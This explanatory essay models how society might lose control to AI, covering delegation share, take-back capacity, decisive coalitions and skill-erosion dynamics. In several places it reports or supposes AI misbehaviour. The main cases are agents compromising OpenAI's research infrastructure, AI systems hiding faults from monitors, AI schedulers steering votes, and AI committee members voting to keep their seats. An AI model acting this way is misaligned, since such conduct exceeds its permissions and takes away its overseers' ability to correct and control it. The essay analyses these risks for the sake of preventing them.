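Counting whole tasks gives different answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents in October completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that company's own figure. So within one industry and one year, the delegation share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. It can be measured, but only after someone has chosen which decisions to count and how much weight to give each.

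How people use a tool matters too. Anthropic (2026), in its June Economic Index report, rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in the company's chat and office products, and about two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks. When the output is a blog post or article, the median chat takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth and the median Claude Code session contains one human prompt.

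There is some evidence that delegation leads to more delegation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study, use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Trust gained through use may explain this, though people who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

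The same experienced users interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people who have had about ten sessions. They delegate more and also step in more, which is the main problem with using the delegation share as the state variable. Someone who lets an AI system handle all their correspondence and accounts, and looks at none of it in a normal week, has still kept control if they can revoke its access and take over. A person who delegates only 5% of their decisions may have lost control if one of those decisions is who can change the passwords.

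The same was true on a larger scale at OpenAI, where people could still stop the work even though agents did most of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents supplied about three-quarters of the working time (calculated for this reference). On 20 July, the company had shut down the service on which it trained its models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

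This problem does not arise in the small model, because take-back capacity is a fixed function of the delegation share. If capacity followed the share that closely in practice, the share alone would be enough as the state variable.

### Take-back capacity

Take-back capacity is much closer to what the two regimes are about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps define it by separating two quantities. The first is how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. This probability can't serve as a state variable because it is a forecast that depends on how the driver will move and where the basin boundaries lie, which a model is supposed to work out. Take-back capacity describes the present, as the first quantity does, but it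 concerns what people *could* do if they tried.

OpenAI's shutdown demonstrated only part of this capacity, because being able to stop an AI system doesn't mean being able to do its work without it. The ability to stop a system is of little use if nobody can live with the consequences for more than a few days. For example, a company could have an off switch for the AI system that runs its payroll but be unable to use it because it has no other way to pay its staff.

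The capacity does seem to change through feedbacks inside the system. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over this work, and that one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time on other improvements. If the agents became unavailable, researchers could not immediately go back to those sessions. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who had gone about five months without writing any code.

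In the Claude Code study, people who knew more about the task delegated more, which complicates the simple story of lost practice. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt in sessions where the person showed expert knowledge of the task, compared with about five for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A coding background made much less difference, since each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of software engineers in completing coding tasks.

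One reading is that directing AI depends on understanding the subject, so people could forget how to write code and still be able to direct AI. Still, directing a working AI system is easier than managing without one. The study also compares different people, so it can't show how several years of delegating change the same person. In the Economic Index survey, people who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and that skills could still be eroding.

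The state variable is hard to measure. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide. The override rate is ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and offers this as evidence that Claude's code works, but the same trend would appear if staff had stopped checking. An organisation could test for this by adding known errors to the AI's output and seeing whether staff notice them. A more direct test would be to withdraw AI from a few randomly chosen departments for a week and count how many of their decisions people could still make to an acceptable standard.

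Delegation can double within months, as the OpenAI figures show, while training a new generation of experts takes years. A model that tracked only the delegation share or only take-back capacity could not represent the period when AI already makes most decisions but people can still take them back, which is a good reason to give each quantity its own equation.

### Who can settle a decision

Both quantities so far treat "people" as a single party, although groups make most important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from groups, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement settles the outcome, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. A decisive coalition with a single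 member is a dictator, a term *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses in a related setting.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. They identify three ways people could lose influence. People may drop out of decisions (*human disenfranchisement*), AI systems may join the deciding groups (*AI enfranchisement*), or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who decide (*AI agenda control*).

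The following example, with numbers worked out for this reference, illustrates how the measures behave. A committee of five people decides by majority, so any three can settle a matter. The table shows how the minimal coalitions change when the membership or the rule changes.

| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
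| Five people, by majority | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, by majority | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems, by majority | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems, by majority | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One AI system alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One person alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If two members leave and nobody replaces them, the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. Their composition does not change, because all the remaining members are human.

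If two AI systems then take the empty seats, the number and size of the minimal coalitions return to their original values, but nine of the ten now include an AI system. When AI takes one more seat, people can no longer settle anything by themselves, but the AI systems can. The human share of seats falls only from 60% to 40% at this step, so an average would understate the change. A better test of human control is whether any coalition made up only of people is decisive.

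The voting rule affects that test. If switching off an AI system takes four votes out of five, a majority of three people cannot do it against two AI members. It also matters whether the AI systems vote alike. Two copies of one model would probably agree on most questions, and under simple majority rule they would then decide the result whenever the three people were split. If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the people will be split three-quarters of the time.

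**AI setting the agenda.** In this case, people hold all five seats again, but an AI system schedules their votes on three budgets, X, Y and Z. Two members prefer them in the order X, Y, Z, two in the order Y, Z, X, and one in the order Z, X, Y. In head-to-head votes, X beats Y by 3 to 2, Y beats Z by 4 to 1, and Z beats X by 3 to 2. If members always vote for the budget they prefer, the scheduler can produce any result it is set up to favour by choosing which pair goes first. If the first vote is between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. Starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with Z against X leads to Y.

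In this case people hold every seat and cast every vote, so all three measures, applied to the vote itself, match the first row of the table. The measures would reflect the scheduler's influence only if an observer counted it as a member of the deciding group, which requires already knowing that it has influence. Leaving an option off the list is even harder to detect. Boudreaux calls this practically invisible, since people would not know about the options they never saw.

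The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Everyone in that coalition has a veto, and nobody outside it affects the choice. The last two rows of the table both fit this description. So does a committee of five people who must all agree, because its only minimal coalition is the whole committee. Identifying AI control therefore also requires the composition measure.

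Boudreaux gives three reasons why people could not easily come back from that state. AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason creates a feedback loop, because groups often choose their own members. Suppose the committee fills its seats by majority vote, and people always vote for people and AI systems for AI systems. If people hold three of the five seats, they eventually hold all five, and if they hold only two, AI systems eventually hold all five. The committee therefore has two stable states, with the boundary between two and three human seats.

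Identifying an end state does not establish that there is a fold. The published summary of Moon and Boudreaux's report gives no value of any outside condition, such as the cost of employing human members, at which the human-controlled state would disappear. A formal end state also need not be stable. In the small model with proportional take-back capacity, full AI control is unstable until c/r reaches 1. Moon and Boudreaux suggest using the end state to judge how far a society is from irreversibility. That distance could be misleading if control can tip long before the end state, as it does in the versions of the small model that have a fold.

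Their practical proposals don't depend on a fold. They recommend tracking the make-up of deciding groups over time, testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, and considering minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. The level matters in the five-member committee, where requiring two people would keep at least one person in nine of the ten minimal coalitions but still let the three AI systems decide everything. Under majority voting, the useful minimum would be three people.

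### The uncooperative share of AI labour

The self-selecting committee tips into AI control only because its AI members vote to keep their seats. If one of the three AI systems reliably voted as the people asked, two people who agreed would still have a majority with its vote. The outcome therefore depends on how many AI systems work against people's instructions, which suggests using the uncooperative share of AI labour as the state variable.

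This share could well have feedbacks of its own, because AI systems increasingly help to build and test their successors, and uncooperative systems might pass on their behaviour or hide faults. It also captures the sudden route to AI control, which the delegation share and take-back capacity mostly do not.

The share of AI labour that is uncooperative is probably the hardest of the four quantities to measure. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its infrastructure, but counting discovered cases does not give this share, because the count misses any system that avoids detection. OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean that systems are behaving better or that they are hiding more successfully.

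The uncooperative share also fails to distinguish human control from AI control when control passes gradually. Every AI system in a ministry might follow instructions faithfully while the officials lost the knowledge they needed to give sensible ones, and the uncooperative share would stay at zero. The measure also depends on whom the AI systems are supposed to cooperate with, since a system that obeys its owner perfectly may be doing what the rest of the population wants to stop.

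### More than two regimes

In the last row of the committee table, one person decides everything. This is a small-scale version of a few people ruling through AI systems they own, the case that the provisional definition of the two regimes left unclear.

Other writers distinguish rule by a few from a loss of control to AI. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) expects a few companies and a few models to dominate at first, so a handful of parties would in effect make decisions that millions of people make now. Power might then concentrate in small groups of people or move away from people entirely. The paper argues that concentration in AI systems could be worse, partly because voters can remove a president and partly because the reasons for an AI's actions may be harder to discover. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* adds a case in which nobody rules and everyone is stuck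 in an outcome that none of them wanted, like countries in an endless arms race. Each country could stop its own AI systems, but none dares to go first. Whether people "can" stop AI then depends on whether one means each country separately or all of them together.

A model that allowed for rule by a few would need a second variable for how widely people share power among themselves. If rule by a few were instead a third stable state on a single line, society would have to pass through it to get from broad human control to AI control. With two variables, society could also move directly to AI control. The difference matters for recovery, because society might be able to return to broad human control from rule by a few but not from AI control, or the reverse.

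Rule by a few might not last, either. A dozen owners could switch off their AI systems, but they could not do the work of a whole administration themselves. If they had dismissed the officials who once did it, they would have very little take-back capacity, and switching off the AI might end their own power. They could then end up approving whatever the systems recommended. They might instead keep a large trained staff to avoid this. No evidence so far favours either outcome, so it is too early to say whether rule by a few is a stable state or a stage on the way to AI control.

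Different sectors may also be in different states at the same time. Suppose a society has many equal sectors that each follow the small model with no reserve and c/r at 0.24, so that AI's share settles at either 40% or 100%, with the boundary at 60%. If half of the sectors have tipped to 100%, the average is 70%. Applying the model to this average would suggest that the whole society was past the boundary and heading for 100%, when half of its sectors were stable at 40%. If the sectors tipped at slightly different values of the driver, the average would rise smoothly, even though each sector would be just as hard to bring back.

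Sectors also affect one another. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power going to them fell by 59.2% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the lost amount. Human control over one system or sector may move the pressure to delegate elsewhere, so a model with many sectors would need to include the links between them.

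## Which quantity could be the slow driver?

The slow driver is phosphorus inflow in the lake model and c/r, the ratio of handing over control to taking it back, in the small model of delegation. Many conditions combine to determine that ratio, and nobody can set it directly. Applying the theory to a real society therefore requires identifying which condition raises it.

A good candidate has to be slow, independent and reversible. It is slow if it changes much less quickly than the state variable, so that the system can settle before conditions change much. It is independent if the state variable is not the main cause of its changes. It is reversible if something can bring it down again, since otherwise it would never fall to the return threshold. Phosphorus inflow meets all three criteria reasonably well, because farming practices change over decades, murky water does not make farmers spread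 more fertiliser, and towns can treat their sewage. AI capability, the ownership of computing power, competitive pressure and people's willingness to hand over decisions each fall short on at least one criterion.

### What happens when the driver is not slow

Mathematicians call the first requirement a *separation of timescales*. The small model shows what goes wrong without it. Take the version with no reserve, which has its fold at c/r = 0.25, and let r be 1 per year, so that at full capacity a decision stays with AI for a year on average. (All numbers from the small model in this section are calculated for this reference.)

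Suppose c/r starts at 0.16, where AI holds a steady 20% of decisions, and then rises by 0.05 a year. It passes the fold after 1.8 years. If c/r had risen very slowly, AI's share would have reached 50% by then, but at this speed the share lags and has reached only about 25%. Someone watching only the share would think society was far from any threshold, when the human-controlled state had already disappeared.

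The lag also gives people time to reverse the driver. If c/r drops back to 0.24 at that moment, AI's share settles at 40%, because it is still well below the 60% boundary for that driver value. A fast driver, unlike a slow one, can therefore overshoot the fold and return without causing a lasting change.

### AI capability

AI capability is the obvious candidate, because firms and governments have more reason to delegate to more capable AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* and *The enrichment paradox* both treat it as the slow driver.

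AI capability is increasing very fast. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks for the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the details. On Anthropic's version of a standard capability index, progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

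OpenAI's figures from November also support this. Its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so some of the increase may come from people choosing better tasks to delegate. Measuring the driver is also becoming a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

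Institutions take much longer to change. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Human capacity takes about seven years to halve if disuse erodes it by 9% a year, as Sahoo assumes. Capability changes too fast to be a slow driver of take-back capacity, and in software it changes at least as fast as the delegation share. If capability and delegation both change within months while human skills and institutions change over years, then take-back capacity is the slow quantity instead, and its decline could push the delegation share over a fold.

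**AI that improves AI.** Capability is not fully independent either, because AI now does part of the research that produces more capable AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.72 (80% of the extra 0.9), which is 38% of all current progress. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the share is 18% or 53%. (These shares were calculated for this reference and leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.) So other inputs, such as computing power and human research, probably still contribute more to capability gains than AI does, but perhaps not for much longer.

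In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the pace of progress in AI capability. Capability depends on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour, as well as compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, multiplying research output by some factor without extra compute requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor, which here means by four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

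If this keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that the compounding will continue. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The recent figures make the first stage look much stronger than Davidson had thought. They are less informative about the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later, even though it has not prevented a doubling so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

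Lowering capability would be difficult. A company can withdraw its own model or pause training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can keep running it, whatever its developer decides. In practice, lowering capability would mean reducing what people are allowed or able to use.

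### Who owns the computing power

If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, capability will follow compute, and whoever owns the chips will strongly influence how fast AI advances and who can use it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The five companies' share was 63% in the first quarter of 2024, so it rose eight percentage points in seven quarters. At the rate of 3.3 times a year given by Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total AI compute grew about eightfold over the same period. Ownership shares therefore change more slowly than capability.

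The shares move slowly because the same few companies keep buying, probably since few others can raise the money and secure the sites and electricity. The chips themselves would allow much faster change. When the total grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of it, so a newcomer who bought every new chip could own most of the world's AI compute within twelve months. New chips would still make up 60% of the total at the rate Bogaart and colleagues give for newly added capacity, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

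Whether ownership is independent depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. The delegation choices of a hospital or a tax office are far too small to influence who owns the world's chips, so for them the ownership of compute is an outside condition. Within the AI industry, it is a result of what companies do. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this as a flywheel and puts the growth in leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

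Most of that money has gone on renting. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI got almost all of this compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. That may be changing, since *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that AI developers are becoming large data-centre companies themselves. A model of the industry would need to treat ownership of data centres as a state variable. A model of society could perhaps treat it as a driver, but only while society's total spending on AI has little effect on who can afford the next data centre. Once most offices have delegated most of their work to AI, that spending may pay for the next data centre.

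An AI system can direct chips that it does not own. Property law recognises people, companies and public bodies as owners, but not software. A company could let an AI system decide which jobs run in its data centres, and approve whatever it recommended, without any change in who owns the chips. Renting already separates ownership from control, because a chip's owner, the company renting it and whoever decides what runs on it may all be different. When agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, ownership of the chips did not change.

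For now, people still seem to set most of the direction at OpenAI. OpenAI says that people choose research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents produce. Ownership figures would not show a change in who sets direction. Detecting one would require records of who or what allocates computing time, and how often a person refuses.

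Compute is easier to reverse than capability. Chips are physical objects in known buildings, they wear out, and about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Two governments could therefore restrict most of it if they agreed to. It is less clear whether they would want ownership to be more or less concentrated. Concentrated ownership leaves fewer parties to persuade in an emergency, but it also gives those few more influence over the rules. Ownership concentration is therefore of little use as a driver in a model until someone works out which effect is larger.

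### Competitive pressure and willingness

Competitive pressure is closer to c in the small model than capability or compute are, because it is a direct reason to hand decisions over. A law firm that delegates its research to AI can charge less than one that does not. This pressure can be strong even among people who worry about where it leads. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies on the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. A company has more need of rules that bind its rivals if it expects to lose ground by slowing down alone.

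People at OpenAI seem to value the agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's staff they would give up to have the most advanced agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The trade was hypothetical, and answers might change if colleagues' jobs were at stake.

Competitive pressure has an obvious weakness as a driver, since it comes from other people's delegation. Once most law firms use AI, the remaining ones have to match their prices. The small model can show how much difference this makes. Let the pressure have an outside part p, which policy can change, and a part that grows with AI's share of decisions x:

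c/r = p + 0.1x

With a 1% reserve of take-back capacity, the balance points satisfy

p = x(1 − x) + 0.01x/(1 − x) − 0.1x

The folds are where the right-hand side stops rising or stops falling as x increases. AI takes over when p reaches 0.211, and human control returns when p drops to 0.090, so the loop width is 57%. The loop width was 31% in the original model, where all the pressure came from outside.

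The total pressure at the two folds has barely changed, at 0.258 for the takeover and 0.179 for the return, compared with 0.260 and 0.179 before. But after the takeover AI holds about nine-tenths of decisions, and that alone accounts for half of the 0.179, so policy has to cut the part it can change by much more. A researcher who measured the total pressure and treated all of it as an outside condition would get the thresholds nearly right but badly underestimate how hard it would be to return. The reserve needed to remove the fold also rises from 3.7% to 4.9%.

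Deliberate willingness to hand over decisions is the easiest of the four quantities to lower. A parliament can forbid automated sentencing, and a company can withdraw an agent's permissions in an afternoon, as OpenAI did when it shut down its training service in July. This also means that willingness does not always change slowly. It may rise for years as people get used to AI, then collapse after one bad incident. Willingness changes slowly enough to act as a driver where a law or professional code fixes what people may delegate. If each user decides alone, it probably follows experience with AI closely enough to be part of the state rather than a driver, as the growth of automatic approval among long-standing users of Claude Code suggests.

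### One quantity in either part

A quantity can be a driver rather than a state variable only because the modeller sets its value. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) models the opinions of a group of people and AI agents on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient should have an operation. Members of the group influence one another in pairs and in threes. The modeller chooses the fraction of the group that is AI, which is the driver, and the equations give the group's average opinion, which is the state variable.

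For some strengths of influence, a very small increase in the AI fraction makes the average opinion jump from one side to the other, or to a state where the group leans neither way. The jump requires a larger AI fraction when people influence each other more strongly, and a smaller one when the AI agents do.

Here the AI fraction is the driver and opinion is the state variable. In the small model, a very similar quantity, AI's share of decisions, is the state variable. Either choice can be right. The fraction is an outside condition if a regulator fixes how many AI systems may sit on a medical panel. But if the panel can vote to add more when it likes their advice, the fraction responds to opinion and needs its own equation.

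The 2022 model does not show whether a jump would be hard to undo. Contucci and colleagues leave time out, and they assume that the group always ends up in whichever state is best overall by the model's own measure. The group's history then has no effect, so it jumps back at the same value at which it jumped forward. The simplest version, with one kind of agent and influence only in threes, makes this easy to see. The average opinion m satisfies

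m = tanh(Km²)

where K is the strength of influence and tanh is a function that keeps m between −1 and 1. As K rises, the group jumps from undecided to united at K ≈ 2.016. But if agents only respond to the opinions around them, an undecided group stays undecided at any K unless something pushes it, since m² is tiny when m is small. A united group stays united until K falls below about 1.72 (calculated for this reference). The same equation can therefore have hysteresis or not, depending on what one assumes about how the group gets from one state to another.

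### If the driver only rises

Capability and the world's total compute have so far only increased. In the small model with a 1% reserve, c/r has to fall only 31% from its takeover value for people to regain control. But if c/r keeps rising, it never reaches that return threshold and the takeover is permanent in practice, just as a lake stays murky if nobody reduces the phosphorus.

However, rising capability does not have to push c/r up indefinitely. The ratio also depends on r, the ease of taking decisions back, which governments could raise by requiring firms to keep records that people can follow or to train staff to work without AI. Taxes on automated work or limits on what firms may delegate would reduce c at any level of capability. It is unclear whether such measures could keep pace with capability if it continues to improve at its present speed.

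A driver that keeps rising quickly might also leave society in neither regime, because the equilibrium for AI's share would move before the share could reach it. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day by the November report. When a quantity rises that fast, no one can observe the level at which it would settle.

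This leads to the objection that the whole two-regime picture is wrong because human control may be a passing phase, not a stable state. People have made society's decisions for as long as there have been societies, but for nearly all of that time nothing else could have made them. The long record of human control therefore does not show that any feedback maintains it now.

The objection could be right in two ways. Human control might be stable today and disappear later, as the driver rises. That is consistent with the theory, because a clear lake is also a stable state that more phosphorus would remove. Or society might already have passed the fold without noticing. Systems move very slowly just beyond a fold, because the forces that used to balance there still nearly cancel. In the small model with no reserve and r at 1 per year, AI's share at c/r = 0.26 takes about 32 years to go from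 40% to 60%, and at its slowest it rises by only half a percentage point a year. At c/r = 0.30 the same climb takes about eight years. Someone who observed the society at c/r = 0.26 for a few years would probably call it stable.

One could tell the two cases apart by disturbing the system and watching whether AI's share returns to its old level. If the share rises briefly, for instance after an emergency, and then falls back, something is holding it at that level. If it stays up or keeps climbing, nothing is holding it there. A rising driver would make the share climb in either case, so the test works only while conditions are roughly constant.

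If human control is still a stable state, a pause in AI development that held c/r at its present value would preserve it. If c/r is already at 0.26, the same pause would only keep the loss of control slow. To stop the loss, people would have to lower c/r, and in the 32-year example they would have to get it down to 0.24 before AI's share passed 60%.

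## What do models of skill and delegation show?

In the small model, take-back capacity adjusts instantly when AI's share of decisions changes. Real skills fade and recover over months or years, so several researchers have given human skill or knowledge an equation of its own. Of the five models below, only two contain a fold. One of those is about people who turn to AI for emotional support, and the other is about a community's stock of general knowledge. The two models closest to delegation at work have a pair of stable states but no fold. (Except where the text credits a named work, the worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this reference from the published equations.)

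### Skill and delegation together

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* follows a person who faces many similar tasks, does some of them alone and hands the rest to AI. Let H be the person's skill, on a scale where 1 means perfect performance, and let K be the AI's skill on the same scale. D is the delegation share. (These letters replace the paper's own so that the next model can use the same ones.)

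dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − fDH]

dD/dt = vD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²]

In the first equation, skill grows through the tasks the person still does alone, and grows faster when there is more left to learn. It fades at rate f through the tasks they delegate. In the second, the person compares their own expected error, (1 − H)², with the AI's, (1 − K)², and delegates more when the AI's is lower and less when it is higher. The constant v sets how quickly they adjust. The factors H(1 − H) and D(1 − D) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

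The model has two stable states, at opposite corners. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The saddle lies between them, at

H = K and D = (1 − K)/(1 − K + fK)

With a decay rate of 2, the saddle is at 33% delegation when AI skill is 0.5, and at about 5% when AI skill is 0.9.

The two states exist only because delegation responds to results. If a rule fixed delegation (D) at 20%, skill would settle at (1 − D)/(1 − D + fD), or 67%, whatever its starting level. People would lose some skill under a fixed rule, but they could not become totally dependent.

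The separatrix runs through the saddle, from the corner where skill and delegation are both zero to the corner where both are 1. People who start above this line lose their skill, while those who start below it keep it. Beginners are more at risk than experts because they become dependent at lower levels of delegation. With the paper's default values (f = 2, v = 3 and AI skill of 0.5), someone with skill of 0.4 ends up dependent if they start by delegating more than about 24% of their tasks, compared with about 43% for someone with skill of 0.6.

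Better AI lowers the limit for everyone. When AI skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit for a person with a skill of 0.6 drops from 43% to about 1.5%. The human state's basin shrinks towards nothing, but the human and AI states both remain stable at every AI skill between 0 and 1, so no fold occurs.

The human state also gets weaker as AI skill rises. Near that corner, a small amount of delegation dies away at a rate of v(1 − K)², which is 0.75 at an AI skill of 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.9. A person who tried AI for a few tasks would therefore go back to working alone 25 times more slowly at the higher skill, which leaves more time for something else to push them across the boundary between the two states. (The paper's proof swaps the rates for the two stable corners, but this does not affect the theorem.)

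Delegation can look like a good decision for a long time. The researchers prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse with it than they would have without it. This happens no later than the point at which they would have caught up with the AI by practising alone. For someone with a starting skill of 0.4, catching up takes 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, but 11 if it is 0.9 and 103 if it is 0.99. An employer who compared assisted and unassisted staff in a short trial of a very good AI would probably see only the initial gain.

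### How far AI skill would have to fall

The researchers also show how the separatrix moves across the whole range of AI skill. For any combination of human skill and delegation between the corners, the separatrix passes through that point at some level of AI skill. If AI skill drops below that level, the person recovers. In principle, then, lowering AI skill far enough can rescue anyone who has any skill left.

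Once someone delegates so heavily that their skill is falling, recovery gets harder with time. As long as the AI outperforms them, they delegate more and their skill keeps falling. They can recover only if AI skill falls below their own current skill, and this threshold drops as their skill does. For example, if they delegate almost everything and the decay rate is 2, their skill drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in about five time units and to 0.05 in another five.

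A permanent floor under human skill would limit this. In the general version of the paper's model, skill fades towards a default level instead of zero, and the dependent state becomes unstable once AI skill falls to that level. With a floor of 0.2, AI skill would have to fall to 0.2. The floor works like the reserve in the small model, but here it has to be large to make the return much easier.

In the version of the model where people also learn from the AI's work while they delegate, a dependent person retains a fixed fraction of the AI's skill, so their skill falls if the AI's does. If the fraction is one half, their skill is 0.45 when AI skill is 0.9 and 0.15 when it is 0.3. They always remain worse than the AI, so slowly lowering its skill never leads them to stop delegating.

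People's beliefs about the AI's skill matter as much as its real skill, because the second equation depends on the comparison they make. Overestimating AI enlarges the dependent basin. A scandal that damaged trust in AI could therefore act like a fall in K, even if the systems were as good as before.

The model also fits poorly with the data on Claude Code. Skilled people delegate less in the model, but Claude Code users who knew more about a task delegated more of it. One variant lets the AI perform better for skilled users, but it doesn't reproduce the pattern in the data because delegation still rises only when the AI's own skill exceeds the user's. The model may describe a student with a homework assistant better than an engineer who directs a team of agents.

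### A threshold that depends on the starting point

*The enrichment paradox* has the same two variables for a whole population, with K now measuring AI capability relative to full human competence:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People learn at rate α on the tasks they still do and forget at rate β on the tasks they delegate. The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents what education could rebuild if skill fell to zero. The last term represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

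Because of that term, delegation falls only if people's lead over AI, H − K, is greater than δD/γ, so the lead they need grows as more people delegate. The stable states are again full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. The first loses stability at K = 1, in the transcritical bifurcation described earlier.

The dependent state stays stable however much AI worsens, because it would lose stability only at K = −δ/γ, a capability below zero. This resembles the irreversible lake, whose lower fold is at a negative inflow. At K = 0, everyone in this model would keep delegating every task to an AI that could do none of them, because everyone else was doing so. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the social-pressure term is unrealistic near full delegation. Without social pressure, the return point would be K = 0, so AI would still have to lose all its capability before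 the dependent state lost stability.

The researchers also simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation and occasional AI failures, and repeated the simulation 50 times at each value of K. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. Its final value was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place a critical threshold near K = 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

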